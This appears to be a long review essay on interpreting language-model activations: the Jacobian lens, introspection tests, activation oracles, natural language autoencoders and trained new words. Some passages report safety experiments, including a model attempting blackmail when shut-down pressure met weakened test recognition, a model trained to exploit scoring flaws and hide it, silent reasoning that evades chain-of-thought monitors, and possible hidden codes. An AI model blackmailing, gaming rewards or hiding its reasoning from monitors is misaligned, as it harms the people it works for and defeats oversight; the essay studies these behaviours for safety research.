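School maths problems were much less affected when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Opus 4.5 can work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 while writing only the answer. The lens shows 21, then 42, then 49, each reaching the top at a later layer. If a model writes "4 + 17 = 21", it no longer has to carry the 21 through its layers, because it can look up that token from any later position. It can also start the next step with all its layers available again. This is why written reasoning helps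 with long problems, and why people can learn something from it about how a model reached its answer.

### Can a model notice a planted thought?

If a model can report the contents of its workspace, it should be able to report a concept that researchers put there. Jack Lindsey tested a version of this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told models that someone might have injected a thought into their activations, added a vector for a concept in some trials, and asked whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models at the task, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It almost never claimed to notice a concept when no vector had been added.

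In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a word that made no sense in context into the model's reply, then asked the model about it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the word's concept to the model's earlier activations, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. So the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether a word was its own, but its explanation can still be false.

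*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeated the first experiment with lens vectors. Adding the vector for "lightning" while the model read the user's message made it name lightning later, when it described the thought, and nowhere else. Across 100 concepts, the model named the right one in most trials when the vector was added at the best strength. The workspace part of an ordinary concept vector worked nearly as well, but the remainder rarely worked even at several times the strength. Because the reply already began with a claim to have detected a thought, the experiment shows that the model can name a planted concept, but not that it notices one unprompted.

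The researchers also found attention heads that seem to specialise in passing workspace content between positions. Switching off such heads, 1% of those in the workspace layers, cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it. A plausible explanation for the reports is that the concept enters the workspace at one position and these heads carry it to where the model answers.

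Models sometimes describe their inner life at length, but it is unclear what those descriptions are based on. When the researchers removed the strongest workspace vectors and asked for a stream of consciousness, the models still wrote fluently but in a detached, mechanical way. Their writing was also detached and mechanical when they described how another person would feel on opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The workspace therefore supports writing about experience in general, and the experiment doesn't show that the models were observing experiences of their own.

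### Single words and flat lists

The lens can name a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and "blackmail" shows up as "black". To get around this, the researchers had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using them. They averaged the activations at the end of the passages and corrected for what all the words had in common. This "template lens" identified "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. Replacing the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven one changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But this lens has some of the tuned lens's tendency to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, and someone still has to choose its vocabulary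 in advance.

The vocabulary also affects what researchers discover. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "什么意思" ("what meaning"). Nanda and two colleagues found that the lens ranked these phrases high after ambiguous text, such as crossword clues, lines of poetry and puns. When they steered Qwen away from the phrases, it was more likely to miss that "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" is a joke, and to reply with facts about nutrition. Nanda calls the result preliminary, and steering can break a model in many ways. If it holds up, the phrases mark a step in which Qwen works out what kind of text it is reading, which the lens would not have shown with an English vocabulary.

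The lens also returns only a plain list, so "dog", "man" and "bite" wouldn't show who bit whom. The researchers say that models may well organise the workspace by assigning roles to concepts, and that the lens couldn't show this. The swaps of lens vectors don't test for such roles either, and neither did the earlier swaps with the opposites of "small".

### Is the workspace a product of the lens?

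Some of the workspace's properties might come from the averaging rather than from the model. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive it. For a direction v, the strength of the lens's response is

‖J v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c,

where a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on later activations. The two other factors run from 0 to 1: ρ_τ is high if the effect stays steady from one later position to the next, and ρ_c is high if it is similar in different contexts. In the "lemon" example, the second coordinate has a large a but a ρ_c of zero, so the lens ignores it.

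None of these factors depends on how much activations vary along v, so a direction the lens picks out can carry almost none of the variance or a great deal of it. The small share that Anthropic found is compatible with the theory but doesn't follow from it. The formula also implies that the lens favours directions whose effects last, which is a reason for some caution about the finding that workspace content tends to persist from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers to track several hidden quantities, and the lens ranked the quantities in nearly the order the theory predicted. They haven't tested the theory on large language models, and they don't argue that the workspace is an illusion.

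The missing workspace in the early layers may also be an artifact. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) treat J as an estimate of the best linear prediction of the model's future final-layer activations. The two would be identical if activations followed a bell curve, but Ostrow and colleagues point out that they don't, and the later layers aren't linear. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both sources of error were largest in the early layers, where the most computation is still to come. Noise there could therefore mean that the lens fails rather than that the model has nothing reportable yet.

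Anthropic's researchers have one result on this point that doesn't rely on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's name with a blend of the embeddings of two countries. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, where the lens's output starts to make sense, the activation stayed close to the one for either country and jumped between them at a threshold. This suggests that something changes at that depth, but the experiment doesn't show that the change makes a state reportable.

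The swaps are harder to dismiss, because an artifact of the reading method wouldn't change the model's answer from eight legs to six. How widely the results apply is still uncertain. Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing but doubts that all the details will carry over to other models. In Qwen 3.6 27B, his team found that swaps weakly affected what the model reported. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of mistakes in their setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

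A larger comparison, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), covered 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's lens vector halfway through the layers made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. In Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of the words at that depth and nearly 99% deeper in the network. These results confirm that lens vectors do what their definition implies, even in small models, but they don't show that small models reason with them.

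### Reasoning that stays off the page

A model can reach a conclusion in its workspace and never write it down. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.5 looked up news about interpretability research and received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. While the model was reading them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model then ignored the results in its reply and didn't say why. In another experiment, the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its reply by choosing an option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option.

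Such silent judgements can affect what a model does. In a well-known test, an assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". With those vectors removed, the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Nanda points out that removing the vectors also makes the model less likely to write the words, and what it writes affects what it does next. The result is decent evidence that recognising a test made Sonnet 4.5 behave better, but it doesn't separate the effect of silent recognition from the effect of writing it down.

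Silent reasoning matters more as models improve. People who monitor AI systems rely heavily on the reasoning that models write before they answer or act. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve difficult problems with no visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning reveals. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason silently closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If so, developers can expect better base models to do more silent reasoning, whether or not they aim for it.

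The Jacobian lens could help with monitoring, since it needs only one extra matrix per layer and produces readable words. Nanda expects it to be more useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour than for confirming them. Anthropic's researchers don't claim that watching the workspace would be enough. It could miss a plan centred on a concept with no single-token name, or a harmful behaviour that the model had practised often enough to carry out automatically, as it does when it breaks a line at the right place. The UK institute judges that no other method can yet fully replace reasoning that people can read.

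## How well can activations be translated into English?

The Jacobian lens can return only single tokens. Since 2024, researchers have tried to get whole sentences by feeding an activation to another language model, called a verbalizer, which describes in English what the activation represents. The descriptions are easy to read, but it is harder to tell whether they reflect what the activation holds or what a well-informed language model would guess.

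### From patching to question answering

Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training if the verbalizer is the same model that produced the activation. A researcher runs the model on some text, copies the activation at one token, and inserts it into a second run on a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The model then continues the second prompt as if it had computed the activation there. The weakness, as Barez and colleagues note, is that the model was not trained on such inputs. A middle-layer activation may look nothing like what the receiving layer normally gets.

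In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a verbalizer, a copy of the model that answers questions about the original model's activations. They collected activations from conversations in which an instruction gave the assistant some trait, such as a formal tone. They then trained the copy on these activations, paired with questions ("What is the assistant's tone?") and answers ("Formal and professional").

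Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. They call the trained models activation oracles. To test them, they used versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without using it. Given activations from a conversation that didn't contain the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second test, where a model followed a hidden encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The oracles' training had included no activations from models with this kind of extra training, so what they learned had generalized. But their answers were often wrong, and nothing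 in the answers showed which ones were guesses.

### Reading the activation or guessing from the text?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that many apparent successes at translating activations into English don't require access to a model's internal states. By privileged information they mean information available from those states but not from the model's inputs and outputs. In one standard test, the verbalizer has to give a fact about something in the text, such as the currency of the United States. The researchers gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B, along with the text but no activations. It scored 64% on average, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer and well above the 38% for Patchscopes.

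They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from activations. On most of the questions, answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as using the LatentQA verbalizer. So a verbalizer could be recovering the text and then answering from its own general knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, they trained the target model on biographies of people who don't exist, then gave it only a person's name and asked the verbalizer about that person. These are the results for country of origin:

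| What the target model had learned | Text-only model, given the name | LatentQA verbalizer, given the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit the names | 36% | 72% |
| The same kinds of facts, shuffled among the names | 2% | 3% |
| Invented names and invented countries | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizer did well only when the name was a clue. With the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than the ones the target model had learned. The researchers also taught a verbalizer the invented facts and gave it activations from a model that had never seen them. It still answered with the invented facts 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question, so it was reporting its own knowledge.

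Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of this test, using shuffled facts. Oracles for the open models they tested answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35%. The prompt contained only a name, which gave no clue to the answer, so some of the information must have come from the activations. They also point out that the activations may have contained little of the information being tested. The target models could answer over 80% of direct questions about the people, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. A low score on the new test therefore doesn't establish that a verbalizer can't read activations, though the critique does show that the older benchmarks can't establish that it does.

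Outside tests of the released oracles mostly support the critics. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports tests on Qwen3 models, supervised by Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan. The researchers wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then picked 54 phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur with either problem, so the tokens alone could not show which one the model had. The oracle gave the same verdict for both problems in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it repeatedly gave 10 and 12, even when the correct answer was −8,369.

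The researchers also asked about topics that Chinese models censor. The oracle sometimes revealed more when they gave it no activations, because it was a version of the same model and its training had weakened the censorship. The oracle did better at detecting steering. When the researchers added a "pirate" vector too weak to change the text noticeably, the oracle detected it, but a model reading only the text could not. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that future tests always include both a run without activations and tasks that can't be solved from nearby words.

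### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for much of what an activation holds. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They judge a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer (AV) reads a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation h in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor (AR) has only the target model's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate of h. Training tries to minimise the average squared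 distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as an embedding. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This initial training also taught the verbalizer to write in Claude's style. To get the summaries, the researchers had asked Claude what a model "must be 'thinking about'", so the verbalizer's descriptions may sound like reports of thoughts partly because Claude's summaries did.

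The next stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. The verbalizer needs this because it produces words, and the reconstruction error can't pass back through words as it does through ordinary layers. Suppose h is (1, 0). If one description leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6), a squared error of 0.4, and another leads it to (0.6, 0.8), a squared error of 0.8, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to get closer to h from whatever the verbalizer writes. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable.

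L does not require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

### What the reconstruction score measures

The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

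Variance measures how much activations differ from one another, and a small difference can matter a great deal. So an English description that explains 60 to 80% of the variance may not express 60 to 80% of what an activation holds. Suppose one coordinate is 3 or −3 depending on the topic of a text, and another is 1 or −1 depending on whether the model represents its situation as a test. A description that covers only the topic explains 9/10 of the variance. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the workspace that the model reasons with explained at most about 10% of an activation's variance, so an NLA could in principle explain 80% and leave out the whole workspace.

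A description can also score well by repeating the text. If the reconstructor were an unmodified copy of the model's early layers, a description that repeated the whole prompt would let it rebuild the activation exactly but would explain nothing. Descriptions from the NLAs for Claude have fewer than 500 tokens, which is often too few to repeat the whole text, but they do quote sentences from it. Even a short quotation can raise the score substantially. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 positions.

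The score doesn't set an upper limit on what English can describe either. The missing 20 to 40% could be information that no English description captures, that the verbalizer hasn't learned to describe, or that the reconstructor misreads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the score kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. We also can't tell from the score whether some concepts need new words.

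Descriptions can become less useful even as their reconstruction score rises. Bazzani and Mossing checked whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method when the model answered a maths problem without writing out any steps, and whether they revealed when a book was written. The descriptions improved quickly on both tests during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, then got worse while reconstruction continued to improve, probably because the verbalizer replaced this information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

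### Editing a description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break between the two lines already contained the word "rabbit" several times.

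The researchers rewrote the description z as z′, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z), and added it to the activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. This worked about half the time, with endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of z′ didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. It did so consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers used an NLA for the layer at which earlier work had located the planning.

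The experiment is good evidence that the activation contained something about the coming rhyme, but not that the rest of the description was accurate. The description also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", though the prompt contained nothing like it. Both versions included this invented phrase, so subtracting one reconstruction from the other should largely cancel it. A vector made from a text that repeatedly mentions mice might also just make the model more likely to write "mouse".

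A second experiment avoids that last problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its standing instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, made a vector in the same way, and added it at the end of the formula. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit contained no number, so it can't have worked by making a particular number more likely. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

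They see this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) proposes a weaker reading, in which the vector acts much like a line in the prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The state would then affect the choice, but instead of a belief, it could just as easily be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards some output. I think the weaker reading is safer, because all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

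### Replies in the wrong language

NLAs have been most convincing when their descriptions led to a discovery researchers could check by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model also still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five such conversations they examined, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

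The model seemed to keep representing the user's real language as something other than English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. A verbalizer that only paraphrased the prompts would have been unlikely to mention Russian. It is also unclear what question someone could have asked an activation oracle to arrive at the same idea.

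### Hidden codes and false claims

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code in which passage order or odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but that also removes ordinary information. Denamganaï got a similar result with a released NLA in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Having an unrelated model rewrite a description changed the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance between it and the reconstruction for a different activation.

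These checks are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but they can't rule out a code based on meaning. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the user is angry" whenever a text was in capital letters, and the reconstructor learned to treat that as a sign of capitals. The reconstruction would stay accurate even if the claim were translated into French, because the translation would keep its meaning. This is a simple case of Šekrst and Geld's main objection, that a description can identify an activation while being wrong about what it represents. The warm start makes this kind of error less likely for a text's topic or style, because the summaries described those correctly. It helps much less with claims about what a model believes or intends, because Opus 4.5 couldn't see the model's beliefs or intentions when it wrote the summaries.

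Some claims in the descriptions are false. Given a text about Korean history, an NLA might identify the subject correctly but name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims against the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

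A false claim in a description makes the reconstruction worse on average, but not reliably enough for the reconstructor to work as a lie detector. Denamganaï took descriptions from 40 conversations and compared each with descriptions of activations from other conversations. The correct description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. He then compared descriptions with fluent copies in which he had changed one claim to make it false. The original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this could be chance. He assumed that the originals were true, but NLA descriptions often aren't, so the real figure could be somewhat higher. Still, one wrong detail evidently changes the reconstruction very little, so training does little to discourage such errors.

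Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbalizer directly for making true claims. When they did this throughout training, it made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. Using the reward only for fifty rounds at the end made claims about the text substantially more accurate with little loss of detail. The reward may help less with claims about the model's own processing, because the judge could only check descriptions against the text and its likely continuations.

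### Information the model can't give when asked

The privileged-information critique came before NLAs but applies to them too, because an NLA's verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, and one can often recover much of the input text from an activation. Bazzani and Mossing give the best reply so far. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a piece of prose and the native language of someone writing in English, phrasing each question in 32 ways. With almost every phrasing, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

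The verbalizer's only input was those activations, so they must have contained information that Qwen couldn't easily use in an ordinary answer. Part of the gain may come from inferences the verbalizer learned to make during training. The advantage should also shrink in stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at all three tasks from the text alone.

NLAs can also reveal facts that a model learned in training and conceals. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its replies, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an automated investigator with an NLA uncovered the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% for one using other tools. The NLA began as a copy of the same model, so it may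 have drawn on its own weights rather than on the activations. If so, its output can still help an investigator find out what the model has learned, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model represented at a particular moment.

NLAs also transfer to related models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that they lose little accuracy on lightly retrained versions of the model they were made for. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs unchanged to 12 models that other researchers had trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions included the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions. The original model's NLA couldn't have had the secret in its own weights, so the word must have come from the activations or from hints in the text.

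Claims about what a model suspects are harder to verify. On a benchmark of real programming problems, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations indicated that it recognised it was being evaluated in 26% of cases, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards thinking of tests, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. The descriptions therefore track something related to being tested, but Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would pass the same checks.

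### Can a description explain a decision?

NLAs have done poorly at predicting how a model would have responded to a different prompt. In one test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had misled it or it would have given the same answer anyway. Performance improved early in training, then plateaued, and none of their changes to the method helped much. jaisood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, likewise found that NLA descriptions mention an influence on a model without indicating whether it changed the outcome.

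*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests such explanations more broadly. It uses claims about how specific edits to a prompt will change a model's behavior, for example that renaming a function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" will change how often the model misstates the function's range. Researchers then make the edit and measure the effect. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone on this test. They suggest that activations may contain little information about how the model would have responded to a different prompt. This seems plausible, since an activation comes from one run on one text.

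The descriptions also don't show whether a model's states are structured like sentences. An NLA can write that a man bit a dog, but the verbalizer would use English grammar even if the activation held only an unordered set of features. To show that the activation itself represents the man as the biter, researchers would have to swap the roles in a description and check that the model then treats the dog as the biter.

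*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a free public website where anyone can try natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, with a warning about invented details. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. Someone whose instruction keeps going wrong could instead read the descriptions at a few tokens after it and look for a recurring theme, such as a mistaken idea about who the user is. They could then check whether that theme explains the problem by changing the instruction and running the model again.

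## Do models have concepts that people have no words for?

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in existing English, so its descriptions may be clumsy or misleading when the model has a concept that English lacks. English might lack only a word for the concept, or it might lack any way to describe it. Before "doomscrolling" caught on, English had no word for compulsively reading bad news on a phone, but people could describe the habit in a sentence. Concepts with no single word are easy to find, but showing that a concept can't be described at all is much harder, because someone might later find a good description.

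### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For example, a model's concept of good code probably overlaps with a programmer's without matching it. They conclude that understanding a model and controlling it are both problems of communication, which people often solve by coining words. Their example of a concept that only a machine had comes from the program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished expert players, and nobody has yet identified the general idea behind it.

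A new word is short, and people can combine it with other words, as they combined "house" with "boat". It may also discourage them from assuming that a model's concept matches a familiar one. In 2017, OpenAI used the name "sentiment neuron" for a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which suggests that the neuron represents what people mean by sentiment. An invented name would remind researchers to check whether it does.

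One objection to coining new words is that existing words are enough, because people can always combine them into longer descriptions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are awkward to reuse, just as it would be awkward to define a house every time we mentioned one. Their case for new words rests more on convenience than on limits to what English can express. That convenience matters much more to researchers who discuss the same concept for years than to someone who can paste a paragraph into a prompt.

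### Training a new word

Neologism learning adds one token to a model's vocabulary and initially gives it the embedding of a neutral word. Researchers then collect ordinary questions, add "Give me a [new word] answer" to each, and pair each question with a response that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. Training changes only the new token's embedding, so the model works exactly as before on any prompt without the new word. Soft prompts are also trained input vectors, but developers usually attach them to every input, whereas a user can put a new word wherever it fits in a sentence.

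The training uses a preference loss. Let g(y) be the change in the log-probability of a response y since training began, c the desired response and r the rejected one. Then

L = −log σ(β[g(c) − g(r)]) − log σ(β g(c)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a fixed number, such as 0.2. At the start, both changes are 0 and L is 1.39. If training raises the log-probability of c by 5 and lowers that of r by 5, L falls to 0.44. If it lowers c by 5 and r by 15, the difference between them is the same, but L rises to 1.44. The second term therefore stops the model from favouring c merely by making r even less likely.

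In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. A stronger model wrote the target responses. The researchers used 100 new questions to measure how far each new word closed the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the targets. For example, Gemma normally wrote about 43 sentences and the targets for one behaviour averaged 1.2, so a word that brought the average down to 22 would close about half the gap.

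The researchers also asked Gemma 12 questions about the meaning of each new word, such as what responses described by the word are like. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction, which the researchers gave to Gemma in place of the new word. Separately, they tried single words that Gemma had given as synonyms.

| Target behaviour | New word | Description | Best synonym |
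|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answer | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overuse of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal with an excuse | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

### What the descriptions miss

The new words did better than the descriptions on average only because of "like". Without that row, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. But overusing "like" is easy to request in English, and the stronger model had produced the target responses when told to use the word as much as possible. The description's low score therefore shows that Gemma couldn't explain a new word it could follow, not that English can't express the concept.

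The condensed description specified a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and mentioned "like" only as one of several fillers. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini included even this mention because Gemma wrote "like" so often in its answers. The word "solitary" probably came from the method, since the new token had started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The token for wrong answers had also started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "small" and "tiny". Training evidently changed what these tokens made Gemma do without erasing all of Gemma's associations with the original word.

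A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description either. The target responses for "wrong answer" contained factual errors or fatal flaws, but the description was an instruction to Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters, cut its answers short and misspell things. It scored 127%, presumably because the judge model rated gibberish as very wrong. The description would be useless to someone who wanted plausible mistakes for a quiz.

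To find out whether a new word can do more than English, researchers need to compare it with a plain English instruction given to the same model. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, did this with Mistral 7B, using the instructions that had produced their training examples. For answers under 50 words, the instruction closed 94.8% of the gap and the new word 95.5%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% of the gap against the new word's 69.2%. When they used both new words in one prompt, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%.

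New words can help when a model understands an instruction but doesn't follow it well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim asked an earlier Gemma model to "ensure" that its answers had 600 to 1,000 words, and none of its answers to the test questions did. When they replaced "ensure" with a new word, a token they had trained, many more answers fell within that range. They also asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. A new word trained to produce varied responses greatly improved the model's chances. English can already express both requests, so the new words improved compliance without expressing anything new.

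A better candidate for a concept without a name is the property of being more probable under Gemini than a reference response. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for this property. Gemma produced responses with the property 67% of the time when the prompt used that word, and 28% of the time when it gave five examples instead. But Gemma produced them 72% of the time when the prompt used the word they had trained for "short", so much of the property may be brevity.

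Stronger models may need trained words less. When the researchers defined a made-up word with ten examples in the prompt, Gemma closed an average of 46% of the gap on five of the behaviours, while Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%.

### "Give me a lack answer"

Some of Gemma's synonyms worked even though they made little sense to the researchers. When asked for ten synonyms of a new word that the researchers had trained to produce one-sentence answers, Gemma claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "no", "absence" and "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut the original Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Flash had no exposure to the new word, but its median reply also fell, from 37 sentences to 4.

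Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The oddness of the request alone doesn't explain the effect, because "record", another word Gemma had suggested, left the length of its replies unchanged. Both models come from Google, so similar training may explain why they agree. It is less certain that people can't understand the word. Someone asked for a "lack answer" might well guess that the answer should leave things out, and the researchers seem to have relied on their own sense of the word.

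More ordinary words also had side effects. Asking Gemma for a "precise" answer moved its answers 48% of the way toward short ones, and asking for an "unrivaled" answer moved them 25% of the way toward flattery. A person who asks for precision may not want brevity, so testing a prompt with and without such a word is a useful way to see what the word changes.

Models sometimes produce made-up words. When Park and colleagues prompted Mistral about its word for child-friendly answers, it used "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect the word was a failed attempt to produce the new token, which had never appeared in a response in the training data. If so, the word doesn't stand for a concept that English lacks, and in any case Mistral defined it in plain English.

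### Preferences hidden in numbers

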